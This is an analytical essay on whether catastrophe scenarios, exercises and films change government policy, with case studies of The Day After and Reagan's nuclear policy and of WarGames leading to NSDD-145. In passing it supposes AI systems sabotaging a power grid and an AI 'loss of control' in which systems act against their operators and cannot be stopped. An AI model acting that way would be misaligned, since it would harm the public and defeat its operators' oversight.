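# How explicit catastrophe scenarios have shifted or failed to shift policy

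## Kinds of catastrophe scenario and the routes by which they reach a decision

A catastrophe scenario is a concrete, step-by-step account of how a disaster could unfold, written to inform or persuade. The disaster may be a nuclear war, a pandemic, a flood, a failure of the power grid or, more recently, an accident or takeover involving artificial intelligence. Governments write such accounts for their own planners. Research institutes, campaigners, novelists and film-makers write them for governments, or for voters who might pressure governments. Official policy changed greatly after some of these works, while others had no visible effect. Even when policy did change, it is often hard to tell how much of the change the scenario caused.

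### Four forms

The simplest form is the published scenario, which people read alone, with no say in how events unfold. Authors often publish several together to discourage readers from treating any one as a prediction. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes one such set of five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from a "slow burn" to a "take-off". British officials want departments to use them as a shared baseline for long-term planning.

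A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people play officials and decide how to respond to an imagined crisis as it develops. The organisers give the players injects, which are new pieces of information that force a decision, such as a hospital reporting a second case or a neighbouring country closing its border. In Dark Winter, a well-known American exercise from 2001, the crisis was a smallpox attack. An exercise normally ends with an after-action report of findings and recommendations. FEMA, the US government's disaster agency, expects this report to record strengths, areas for improvement and corrective actions, so an exercise can produce a list of tasks as well as leave an impression on the players.

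In a wargame, each side's moves change the situation its opponent faces, so the organisers cannot write most of the crisis beforehand, as they can for a tabletop exercise. Wargames therefore suit the study of rivalry, such as what two governments would do if each believed the other was close to a decisive AI system, while tabletop exercises suit testing whether one government's procedures would work. Organisers use the two names loosely, and many events mix the forms.

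A dramatization is a film, television programme or novel that presents a disaster as a story, as *The Day After* did for nuclear war on American television in 1983. It can reach millions of people who would never read a government report, but it rarely includes a recommendation.

### Scenarios, forecasts and reasonable worst cases

A scenario describes one possible course of events, whereas a forecast is a claim about probability. The two are easy to confuse because a well-told scenario feels likely. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to picture but can only lower its probability. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of occurring (0.8 to the tenth power).

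The disaster may still be much more likely than the scenario that leads to it. If three other sequences lead to the same disaster, each has the same 11% chance, and only one of the four can happen, the chance of the disaster is about 43%. Refuting one step of a scenario therefore does not rule out the disaster, and an author who makes every step believable has not shown that the disaster is probable.

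Emergency planners use a third kind of statement, the reasonable worst case. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as the worst plausible version of a risk, after planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. In the register, a public list of the most serious dangers facing the country, the reasonable worst case for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen is that half the population falls ill. The government adds that the real share could be higher or lower. It rates likelihood separately from severity, in five bands from below 0.2% to above 25%, and places the pandemic in the 5–25% band. These percentages cover the next five years for natural hazards and accidents, but only the next two for terrorism, cyber attacks and other malicious acts, because those threats change faster.

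The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) describes drafting the worst case before judging its likelihood and the harm it would do, which keeps severity and likelihood apart. Under an internal guide to the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials should describe a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk in enough detail to plan from and to compare risks. According to the guide, too specific a description can prevent them from carrying out parts of the assessment. Anyone writing about an AI catastrophe faces the same trade-off. Planners need details to work out how many staff or spare servers a response would take, but each detail narrows the event whose probability someone must estimate.

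British planners apply this method to acute risks, meaning sudden events with a beginning and an end. They class AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and assess it separately.

### What it means to shift policy

"Shifting policy" can refer to at least six different results, and evidence for one of them is often presented as evidence for another.

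| Stage | What has changed | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Officials or the public know the scenario and talk about it | Audience figures, press coverage, diaries |
| Belief | They think the danger is real and hold a view of its cause | Surveys taken before and after, letters, memoirs |
| Agenda | Someone with authority has put the problem up for discussion | Hearings, cabinet papers, questions in parliament |
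| Decision | A government has adopted a law, order, plan or treaty | The text itself |
| Money and staff | People have budgets and instructions to carry it out | Appropriations, staffing records, stockpiles |
| Survival | The change has outlasted the person who sponsored it | Later budgets, audits, repeals |

A scenario can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. A film may attract a huge audience that already agrees with it, and so get attention without changing beliefs. People who believe a scenario can also disagree about what problem it shows. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, the political scientist Paul Cairney (2018) distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of knowledge, from ambiguity, where a problem can be understood in more than one way. More evidence reduces uncertainty but may not reduce ambiguity. Two ministers could both be convinced by the same account of an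 AI system sabotaging a power grid, but if one takes it as a lesson about network security and the other as a lesson about controlling the companies that build AI, they will want different laws.

A scenario can also reach the agenda without changing policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts adoption as a success only when a government selects one idea from competing alternatives and formally makes it policy. Most proposals on an agenda face such competition, including from the option of doing nothing. Even after a decision, a policy can lapse for mundane reasons. A government can announce an AI emergency unit and fund it for one year, and the next minister can close it. The scenario behind the unit would then have succeeded at four or five stages but changed very little.

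The six stages do not always come in order. An official may vote for a measure because a party leader wants them to, without believing in the danger, and money sometimes arrives before the law that sets out what it is for. Cairney calls the tidy policy cycle the biggest work of fiction in policy studies. In that cycle, governments identify a problem, weigh solutions and then choose the best.

### Policy windows and focusing events

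The most widely used alternative to that cycle comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. It describes three streams that run largely independently. The problem stream consists of the issues competing for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists develop and revise, often for years or decades. The political stream includes elections, changes of personnel and the public mood. Major change becomes possible in a policy window, a short period when attention, an available remedy and political will coincide.

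The most important point for scenario writers is that attention shifts from one issue to another within weeks, while a workable proposal takes far longer to prepare and make acceptable. By the time a window opens, in Kingdon's words, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". People who succeed therefore tend to have the remedy first and look for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon called them policy entrepreneurs, a term that covers anyone, inside or outside government, who invests time and reputation in promoting a change.

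One of Kingdon's own cases is the health maintenance organisation, which provides members with medical care for a fixed fee paid in advance. By 1970 the cost of the main US public health insurance programmes was rising quickly, and the Nixon administration wanted a health initiative of its own. Paul Ellwood, a physician from Minneapolis, was already promoting prepaid care, which some American medical groups had offered for decades. Officials took up the idea, and Congress passed a law supporting it in 1973.

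Policy windows can open on a schedule, as after an election, or without warning. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a short guide for campaigners, lists several ways they close: the problem appears to be fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that most close before anyone has used them.

Kingdon's theory has weaknesses that limit how far it can be relied on. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's work or later summaries of the theory, but only 334 stated in their abstracts that they applied it. An earlier review, quoted in the same work, complained that researchers shared Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing definitions. When definitions are this loose, a historian can nearly always find a policy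 window once a law has passed. Kingdon also built the theory to explain how issues reach the agenda, and other scholars have only more recently extended it to decisions and what follows them. The theory works best as a list of conditions to check beforehand, and is less help in explaining whether a policy gets money and staff and survives.

Sudden disasters can open policy windows. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, which he defines as sudden, rare and harmful real events that draw public and official attention to a problem. The public and policymakers learn of such an event at about the same time, so officials have little chance to prepare their account of it. For example, Congress had been arguing since the 1970s over bills on who should pay for spills at sea when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground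 and spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989. The spill made the issue urgent, and the Oil Pollution Act, much of which had already been drafted, became law in August 1990.

Marc Hudson's *Focussing Events* stretches the term "focusing event" to include a book or film that "everyone" is talking about. Under Birkland's stricter definition, a catastrophe scenario is not a focusing event, because nothing has happened and nobody has been harmed. An official who could dismiss an imagined oil spill as far-fetched cannot do so once there is oil on a beach. Evidence that disasters change policy is therefore poor evidence that stories about disasters do. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* stresses that even real events have different effects at different times and in different areas of policy. A scenario may still give people a remedy, and a way of understanding the danger,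 before any event occurs.

### Four routes to a decision

A scenario can reach a decision because it strikes a leader. Policymakers can attend to only a tiny part of what they are responsible for, and Cairney points out that they rely on emotion, moral reasoning, gut instinct and habit to deal with the rest. A vivid account can therefore persuade a president or prime minister in an evening when many briefings have not, and the leader can order a review the next morning. But the effect depends on that one person's conviction and time in office, and if no remedy has been prepared, the review may be the only result.

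Staff may also use a scenario to advance a proposal they already hold. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon's description of such entrepreneurs, who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". An official who has wanted a larger vaccine stockpile for years will circulate an alarming smallpox exercise as readily as an alarming influenza report. The practical advantage of this route is that the proposal already exists and somebody knows how to carry it out. But it is especially hard to show that the scenario caused the change, because the proposal came first and the scenario may have affected only its timing or size.

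Pressure can come from the public, usually after a dramatization or heavy news coverage. The scenario's author doesn't need access to officials, but does need an audience large enough for politicians to notice. The audience's demands may be vague, which lets a government respond with a speech instead of a change in policy. Tobacco control shows what it takes to turn public concern into law. In Cairney's account, campaigners combined the medical evidence with appeals about harm to children, estimated the cost of the economic damage, and described smoking as an epidemic. They also countered the right to smoke with a right to clean air.

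Finally, an institution may be obliged to respond. A law may require an agency to plan for certain dangers, an exercise programme may require a reply to each recommendation, and a legislature can question ministers. The British risk register works partly this way. The officials responsible for each risk must write a reasonable worst case whether or not the danger interests them, and they must show how chronic risks, including AI, could make sudden emergencies worse. This route depends less on anyone's enthusiasm, so it is more likely to outlast a change of minister.

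Even a government that is obliged to respond to a scenario may not be obliged to act on it. On 20 February 2026 a UK parliamentarian asked whether the next risk register would include scenarios of AI loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and cannot readily be stopped. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 25 February, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the government kept all the register's risks under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk. The guide to the 2026 register still lists AI as a chronic risk.

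## Whether The Day After changed nuclear policy, and how to judge such claims

When policy changes after a famous scenario appears, crediting the scenario requires evidence that it, and not something else, caused the change. *The Day After* is the usual example of a dramatization that succeeded. Its admirers credit it with turning President Ronald Reagan against nuclear weapons, and so with the treaty he signed with the Soviet Union four years after the broadcast. The evidence is unusually good for a case of this kind because Reagan kept a diary, his staff wrote about how to respond to the film, and several teams of researchers surveyed the public before and after it aired.

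### Six tests of attribution

A claim that a scenario changed policy should pass six tests. The most basic is that the decision-maker encountered the scenario before the policy first appeared on paper. The dates of these two events often differ from the dates in the newspapers, because a president may see a film weeks before the public does, and a treaty may grow out of an offer made years earlier.

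Documents from the time should mention the scenario too. Diaries, minutes and memoranda are stronger evidence than memoirs and interviews, because the people writing them did not yet know how events would turn out. There should also be an account of who saw the scenario, what they did next and how that led to the decision. Each of the four routes to a decision leaves its own traces, such as a leader's order, a staff proposal with the scenario attached, letters from voters or a formal reply to a recommendation.

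Evidence that a scenario changed policy should show that rival causes were weaker and that the policy would probably have differed without the scenario. These two tests can conflict. A scenario may matter much less than an election or a war and still settle the timing or wording of a law. It may also be the most visible cause of a law that officials would have passed a month later anyway.

The last test is whether the change lasted, which shows how much it mattered but says little about what caused it.

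A document supports a claim only to the extent that someone would be more likely to write it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a historian starts with a 20% chance that a film changed a policy, or odds of 1 to 4. A memorandum that is three times as likely to exist if the film changed the policy as if it didn't raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. A document that is equally likely either way leaves the chance at 20%, however vivid it is. A president's remark that a film about nuclear war was depressing is therefore very weak evidence that the film changed policy, since almost any viewer might have written it.

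People who plan to show a scenario to officials can make its effect easier to judge by recording the officials' positions, budgets and draft plans beforehand and checking the same items some months later. They can also show the scenario to half of a group first and compare the two halves before showing it to the rest.

### Why famous successes mislead

People remember the scenarios that seemed to change policy. Few historians ask what effect NBC's 1982 miniseries *World War III* had, or *Testament*, a film about a Californian town dying of radiation sickness that reached cinemas within weeks of *The Day After*. Suppose that twenty nuclear dramas appear in a decade, and that each has a one-in-ten chance of being followed by a relevant but unrelated policy change. On average, two of the twenty will look influential even though none was. Researchers can correct for this by listing comparable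 scenarios before looking at what followed them, and by counting the failures.

People who claim that a film changed policy often have an interest in the claim. JoBlo's *Did 1983's The Day After prevent a nuclear war?* quotes Nicholas Meyer, who directed *The Day After*, as saying that it put Reagan into "such a tailspin" that he signed the treaty. Far Out's *The TV movie that changed the course of the Cold War* dates the remark to a 2023 interview with The Hollywood Reporter. That year, Meyer was trying to persuade streaming companies to make a new version of the film. The maker of a new film about Reagan wrote an August 2026 column in Jewish World Review that credits *The Day After* with changing Reagan's view of whether a nuclear war could be won.

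Campaigners also have an interest in crediting the film. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018) gives it a major role in shaping American opinion about nuclear weapons. The group's members appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Officials may prefer to attribute policy changes to moral awakening rather than to bargaining and electoral calculation.

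One widely repeated piece of evidence turned out to be false. Reagan supposedly sent Meyer a telegram after his summit with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, saying that the film had played a part. Meyer said in 2010 that the telegram was a myth and that the sentiment came from a friend's letter.

### The film and its audience

*Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) traces the production and reception of *The Day After*. Brandon Stoddard, who ran film production at the ABC network, had the idea for the film after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. *The Day After* follows farmers, doctors and airmen in and around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, before and after Soviet missiles strike. When the Defense Department insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war, the film-makers went ahead without its help.

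ABC presented the film as apolitical, but Meyer told journalists that the network was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". Members of the administration had been assuring the public that a nuclear war was survivable, and one defence official had recommended digging holes and covering them with doors and dirt. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals, obtained advance copies, trained speakers and organised viewing parties. One activist boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue".

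ABC showed *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million, a record for a television film. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, say only that it exceeded 80 million. By either figure, at least a third of Americans watched.

### What the surveys found

Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, reports a nationwide telephone survey conducted on the evening of the broadcast, with 510 interviews before the film and 418 after it. The interviewers asked about military spending, a freeze, disarmament, the likelihood and severity of nuclear war, and whether people felt they could do anything about it. Support for a mutual freeze, opposition to unilateral disarmament, and beliefs about how likely or how terrible a nuclear war would be did not change. Adjusting for age, education, sex and party made no marked difference.

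The one significant shift favoured President Reagan. Interviewers asked whether he or Walter Mondale, a contender for the Democratic nomination, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. Nearly 47% declined to name either man before the film, and 58% after it. In the journal version of the survey, Crossen and colleagues, including Adams, call this a rally-round-the-flag effect. The term seems strong for an increase in people declining to choose between two politicians. The team also checked for changes in behaviour by examining messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement against nuclear weapons.

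If these were simple random samples, the margin of error on a difference between them would be a little over six percentage points. The 11-point shift towards Reagan is well outside that margin. But the polls could have missed a real four-point change in support for a freeze, which would be about four million people in an audience of 100 million. Support also had little room to grow, since polls in 1982 had already found as many as eight in ten Americans in favour of a freeze. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) finds that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was falling by the time the film appeared.

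A survey that starts on the evening of the broadcast also misses any change that occurred during the weeks of argument beforehand. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, avoided part of this problem by questioning the same people two weeks before the film and again afterwards. They found substantial effects. People thought about nuclear war more, rated their own chances of surviving one lower, and felt less able to prevent it. They were nevertheless more likely to say that they intended to take part in antinuclear activity, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the other changes also appeared among people who had not seen it, so the controversy probably contributed to them.

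These results are compatible with Adams's because Schofield and Pavelchak asked mainly about feelings, expectations and intentions, while most polls had asked about government policy. A film can make people think more about a danger without changing what they want done about it, and saying they intend to campaign is weaker evidence of the film's effect than actual campaigning. Even the distress was milder than psychiatrists and broadcasters had feared. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), based on a telephone survey of parents the night after the broadcast, found that the film had not been very upsetting overall.

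In February 1987 ABC ran something close to the opposite experiment with *Amerika*, a seven-part series about the United States under Soviet occupation. The occupying troops travelled under a United Nations flag. Critics feared the series would stir up hatred, much as conservatives had feared *The Day After* would spread panic. Adams again polled before and after the broadcast. The Ethics and Public Policy Center in Washington (EPPC, 1987) reports his figures second-hand, from a newspaper column.

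| Question | Before *Amerika* | After, among viewers |
|---|---|---|
| The United Nations is doing a good job | 49% | 50% |
| The US spends too much on its military | 45% | 42% |
| The US spends too little on its military | 15% | 15% |
| Americans take their freedoms for granted | 80% | 78% |

None of these changes is large enough to mean much. The two productions leaned in opposite political directions and neither changed opinion on policy, so the result for *The Day After* is less likely to have been peculiar to that film or the evening it aired.

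### What Reagan and his staff wrote at the time

Even if the film did not change public opinion, it could still have influenced policy through the president. Reagan watched a tape of it at Camp David on the morning of 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, he wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Accounts of the film's influence nearly always quote those words but seldom include his conclusion that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". Deterrence, the threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons, was already American policy. The entry does not record a change of mind about nuclear strategy, though some popular accounts say it does.

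Reagan's staff treated the film as a public relations problem. Kevin Hopkins, who directed the White House Office of Policy Information, saw it on 2 November. The next day he sent Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's closest aides, a memorandum proposing ways to limit the damage or turn the film to advantage. The memorandum is in *The Day After* (1983), a file of Meese's papers. Hopkins wanted the president to speak on national television for five minutes immediately before the film began. A speech earlier in the week might enlarge the audience, but this one would reach nearly everyone already about to watch without doing so.

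The address Hopkins drafted cites steps the administration had already taken, including Reagan's offer to remove a whole class of missiles from Europe, the talks on reducing long-range missiles, and the missile-defence research programme Reagan had announced in March. It names the complete dismantling of both countries' nuclear arsenals as the eventual goal. According to the draft, a freeze would leave thousands of warheads aimed at American cities and give the Soviet Union no reason to negotiate.

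Hopkins also drafted a newspaper article advising supporters of a strong defence on how to discuss the film. He wanted them to agree that nobody could win a nuclear war and move the argument on to how to prevent one. He advised them not to mock the film's dialogue, attack ABC, complain of political bias, deny that nuclear war was possible or quibble over how bad it would be. This is the best documentary evidence that the film affected anything inside the White House. The film led at least one official to urge his own side to drop its reassurances about survival, but he did so to protect existing policy.

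Reagan had reached a similar view by 18 November. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over", presenting it as a reason to continue on the same course. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the broadcast and told viewers that the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, and that American policy had rested on that belief for decades. Reagan gave much the same answer two days later. He does not seem to have dwelt on the broadcast. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for 20 November mentions his wife's absence, Israeli air raids and an old Errol Flynn film, but not *The Day After*.

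Hänni (2016), in *A chance for a propaganda coup?*, describes a campaign that went well beyond one interview. The administration took unusual care not to attack the film or its makers in public, and it worked with private conservative organisations to use the film in support of a strong deterrent and its own arms control proposals. Hänni judges that the campaign succeeded, because the debate turned from the horrors of nuclear war to the means of preventing it, where the administration had ready answers. The film itself proposed no remedy, which left room for others to promote theirs.

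### The strongest case for influence

The best argument that the film changed policy concerns its effect on Reagan rather than on public opinion. Reagan was a former actor who took films seriously, and in June 1983 he had asked his top general about computer security after seeing the thriller *WarGames*. The timing also fits. He saw *The Day After* that October, and on 16 January 1984 he gave a televised address on relations with the Soviet Union that was far more conciliatory than his "evil empire" speech of March 1983. The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality* points out that shortly after seeing the film he spoke of a dream that nuclear weapons would be "banished from the face of the Earth". In December 1987 he and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both countries to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between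 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 of them.

There is also good reason to think Reagan's personal convictions mattered. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he and Gorbachev discussed giving up nuclear weapons altogether. In the Miller Center's *Does 'The Brink of War' ring true?*, a member of the American team recalls pleading with the president, along with Richard Perle and Kenneth Adelman, not to agree to go to zero. A more conventional president would hardly have needed persuading. If *The Day After* strengthened Reagan's convictions, it could have affected policy without being mentioned in any official document.

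Some writers make stronger claims for the film. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) presents the argument of *Apocalypse Television*, a book whose subtitle credits the film with helping to end the Cold War. Kimball (2023) argues in *40 Years After 'The Day After'*, written for the Arms Control Association, that it mobilised the nation and some of its leaders. In Brunet and Fryers's *Can anybody hear us?* (2023), the historian Luc-André Brunet calls it an exaggeration to say that the film changed the course of the Cold War, but counts it as one of many factors in President Reagan's turn towards conciliation, which some historians call the Reagan Reversal.

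### Rival causes

The main difficulty is that Reagan held most of these views before he saw the film. The historian Leffler writes that Reagan detested nuclear weapons, feared that nuclear war would lead to Armageddon and thought mutual assured destruction, the balance of terror between the superpowers, was mad. The New York Sun's *The Power of Wishful Thinking* reviews a book on his "hidden agenda" against nuclear weapons. In a radio address in April 1982, eighteen months before he saw the film, Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

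Reagan's policies had earlier origins too. In November 1981 he proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned deployment of new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. On 23 March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme in Hopkins's draft. Santese's *The SDI* notes that this surprised some of his staff. In Overpeck's summary of Reagan's memoirs, the film and the discovery that some officers on both sides thought a nuclear war winnable led him to speed up research on missile defence. Gorbachev's objections to that programme became the main obstacle at Reykjavik. Popular accounts, however, often claim that the memoirs say the film led directly to the INF Treaty.

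Other events in the same months could explain the new tone of January 1984. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing everyone on board. In early November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83 and Miscalculation* describes a telegram of 5 November in which KGB headquarters told its officers in London to look for signs of an imminent first strike, but notes that the sources are meagre. It is also unclear how much Reagan knew about the Soviet alarm by January, so Able Archer is a weaker alternative explanation than is often claimed.

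Reagan's briefings on American war plans are better documented. National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* dates his first full briefing to 26 February 1982. On 18 November 1983 the defence secretary and the country's most senior general took him through the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He called this "a most sobering experience" in his diary, a few lines after dismissing *The Day After* as propaganda. In the same entry he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should reassure them, and that he and Shultz had discussed forming a small group of experts to open channels to Moscow. The January speech seems a natural next step from that conversation. The film may have prepared Reagan to take the briefing more seriously, but he did not connect the two.

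School revision notes from SimpleStudy's *Representation and Commemoration of the Past* list the film, the airliner, a war-plan briefing, Able Archer and the freeze movement as factors behind the change. The list is easy to defend because it doesn't include how much each factor contributed. It also omits the November 1984 election, which gave Reagan a reason to sound less warlike whether or not the film had affected him.

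The treaty also required Soviet consent, which the film could not replace. Vigil's *Elusive Equality* (2014) traces the missile dispute to well before Reagan's presidency. The Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles in 1976, and NATO decided in 1979 to station American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. The dispute worsened immediately after the broadcast. West Germany's parliament approved the American missiles on 22 November 1983. The Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks the next day, according to the note published with Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 23 November. The United States and the Soviet Union did not resume arms negotiations for more than a year.

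Gorbachev took power in March 1985. In February 1987 he agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from missile defence, which cleared the way for a treaty. The final treaty covered more missiles than the 1981 US proposal, but the main US demand dated from that proposal. The Soviet position had changed most, and Soviet television did not show *The Day After* until 1987.

Historians disagree about why Soviet policy changed. President George Bush said in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, reports that former Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, denied that American military power had intimidated them, and he credits critics of the arms race with the change. If Wittner is right, the film might have contributed by strengthening those critics. But the movement was large before the film, with hundreds of thousands of people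 marching in New York in June 1982, and Crossen and colleagues found no new wave of activism after it.

### Verdict

The two policy claims need separate verdicts, because a president can change his tone alone but cannot sign a treaty alone.

| Test | Reagan's conciliatory turn, from January 1984 | The INF Treaty, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| The change came after the film | Yes for the tone; no for his wish to abolish nuclear weapons | Yes for the signing; no for the American offer of 1981 |
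| Documents from the time mention the film | Yes, but as a reason to keep a deterrent and continue existing policy | The 1983 diary and memorandum give no support to the claim |
| A mechanism links the two | Plausible: the president watched it and was moved | Weak: the chain runs through four years and another government |
| Rival causes are weaker | No: earlier beliefs, the war-plan briefing and the election are at least as strong | No: Gorbachev's concessions are far stronger |
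| Policy would probably have differed without it | Perhaps in urgency or wording, probably not in direction | Very unlikely |
| The change lasted | Yes, through Reagan's second term | Yes, until the United States withdrew in 2019 |

The evidence supports, at most, Brunet's view that *The Day After* was "one factor among many" in the change of tone, and even that may overstate its influence. It does not support the claim that the film led to the treaty. The film's clearest effects were a huge audience, more worry about nuclear war and a White House campaign to defend the policies that the film's admirers hoped it would overturn. Advocates who want a film about AI to produce a treaty cannot cite *The Day After* as a precedent, although it is fair evidence that a president will watch such a film and that his staff will prepare a response.

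## Choosing the reader, from presidents to their staff

Anyone who writes a catastrophe scenario has to decide whether to aim it first at a leader, at the officials who draft directives, budgets and bills, or at a wide audience. These readers need different things, so a text written for one often fails with another.

Leaders do read and watch such works. Vice President JD Vance has said he read *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. A leader has little time and no use for technical detail, but can put a question to several departments at once and expect an answer within days. The difficulty is access, which few authors can plan on. The thriller *WarGames* reached Ronald Reagan through a personal connection. Lawrence Lasker, one of its two screenwriters, had as a boy served Reagan hors d'oeuvres at his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’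 Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls seeing Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway shortly before the film opened. He signalled that he would call her, and the next day he arranged a screening through her office.

Officials are easier to reach than the politicians they serve, and many outlast them. They need details that a leader can do without, such as which systems would fail, which agency has the legal authority to act and what a remedy would cost.

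A wide audience gives legislators a reason to hold hearings, but the author has little control over which bill they attach to the story.

*WarGames* reached all three kinds of reader within months, with different results.

### From Camp David to a directive

In the film, a teenager dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, starts what he thinks is a game, and nearly sets off a nuclear war. Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, doubted that anyone could reach a military computer by telephone. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, uses interviews and documents from Reagan's presidential library to describe how they checked. They asked Willis Ware, who ran the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military. Ware, who had helped design software for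 the real NORAD computer, told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a port open. He had warned about the dangers of networked computers in an April 1967 paper, with little effect.

*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, told MEL Magazine that Nancy Reagan was the first to ask whether the film's plot could really happen. On 8 June the president met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks. Reagan put down his index cards, recounted the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey said he would look into it, and a week later he told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think."

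The answer came from Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense for command, control, communications and intelligence. Latham had been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA). He knew that the agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems and reasoned that they could one day do the same to the United States. He was also an old friend of Ware's. Latham and the film he vouched for had therefore both drawn partly on Ware's expertise, so his answer was weaker independent confirmation than it must have seemed to Reagan.

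Fifteen months of studies and memoranda followed. On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), of which Kaplan names Latham as the main author. *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), as the directive was titled, made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computers. He could review and approve all standards and equipment, and assess other agencies' security budgets each year. A new committee would set operating policies. NSA staff would serve as its secretariat, and whoever held Latham's post would chair it. The directive covered both classified information and unclassified government information whose loss could harm national security, which extended the NSA's authority to civilian agencies.

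Kaplan writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including those of businesses and private citizens. The signed text does not support that. The government was to encourage, advise and, where appropriate, assist private firms, and the NSA could not examine another department's facilities without the approval of that department's head. An undated draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* was more ambitious, calling for improving "the Nation's capabilities" where the final version has "the government's capabilities".

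### A plan older than the film

The NSA's own historian, Johnson (1999), describes a much longer struggle in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, dating the first formal request to put the agency in charge of computer security to 1967. In 1972 a team testing a Defense Intelligence Agency system broke in so thoroughly that someone at a distant terminal took control of it. The Defense Department opened a computer security centre in January 1981 with the NSA director's backing.

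Control of the policy was already in dispute. President Jimmy Carter's 1977 directive had given the Commerce Department part of the work. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, feared that Carter would give it more, and stalled in the hope of a better decision from the next administration. Johnson credits NSDD-145 to a group of National Security Council staff under Kenneth deGraffenreid, who "pushed hard for NSA involvement". He does not mention Reagan's question when explaining the directive's origins. His explanation is also flawed because it includes the exposure of John Walker's spy ring. Walker was not arrested until May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive.

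*National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), an early draft of the directive, supports part of this account. A CIA official wrote on its routing sheet, dated 7 September 1983, that deGraffenreid had convened a small group to rewrite Carter's directive. The group had first met on 29 August and was working from an NSA draft. The official warned that adding computers to a telecommunications policy significantly changed its scope, and called the NSA's proposed role controversial.

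The sheet does not mention the film. This is only weak evidence that the film played no part, because an official alerting a superior to a dispute between agencies might well leave it out even if it had started the process. The group first met twelve weeks after Reagan's question, so the dates fit either explanation.

*Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the American privacy group EPIC, quotes a later NSA memorandum in which a special assistant to the agency's director wrote that "NSA engineered" the directive "through the Reagan Administration".

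Real break-ins were also in the news in 1983, when reporters were following the "414s", a group of young hackers who had got into government and company computers. One of them testified at the hearings on which the House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials' *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) is based. These intrusions would have raised official interest in the subject even without a Hollywood film.

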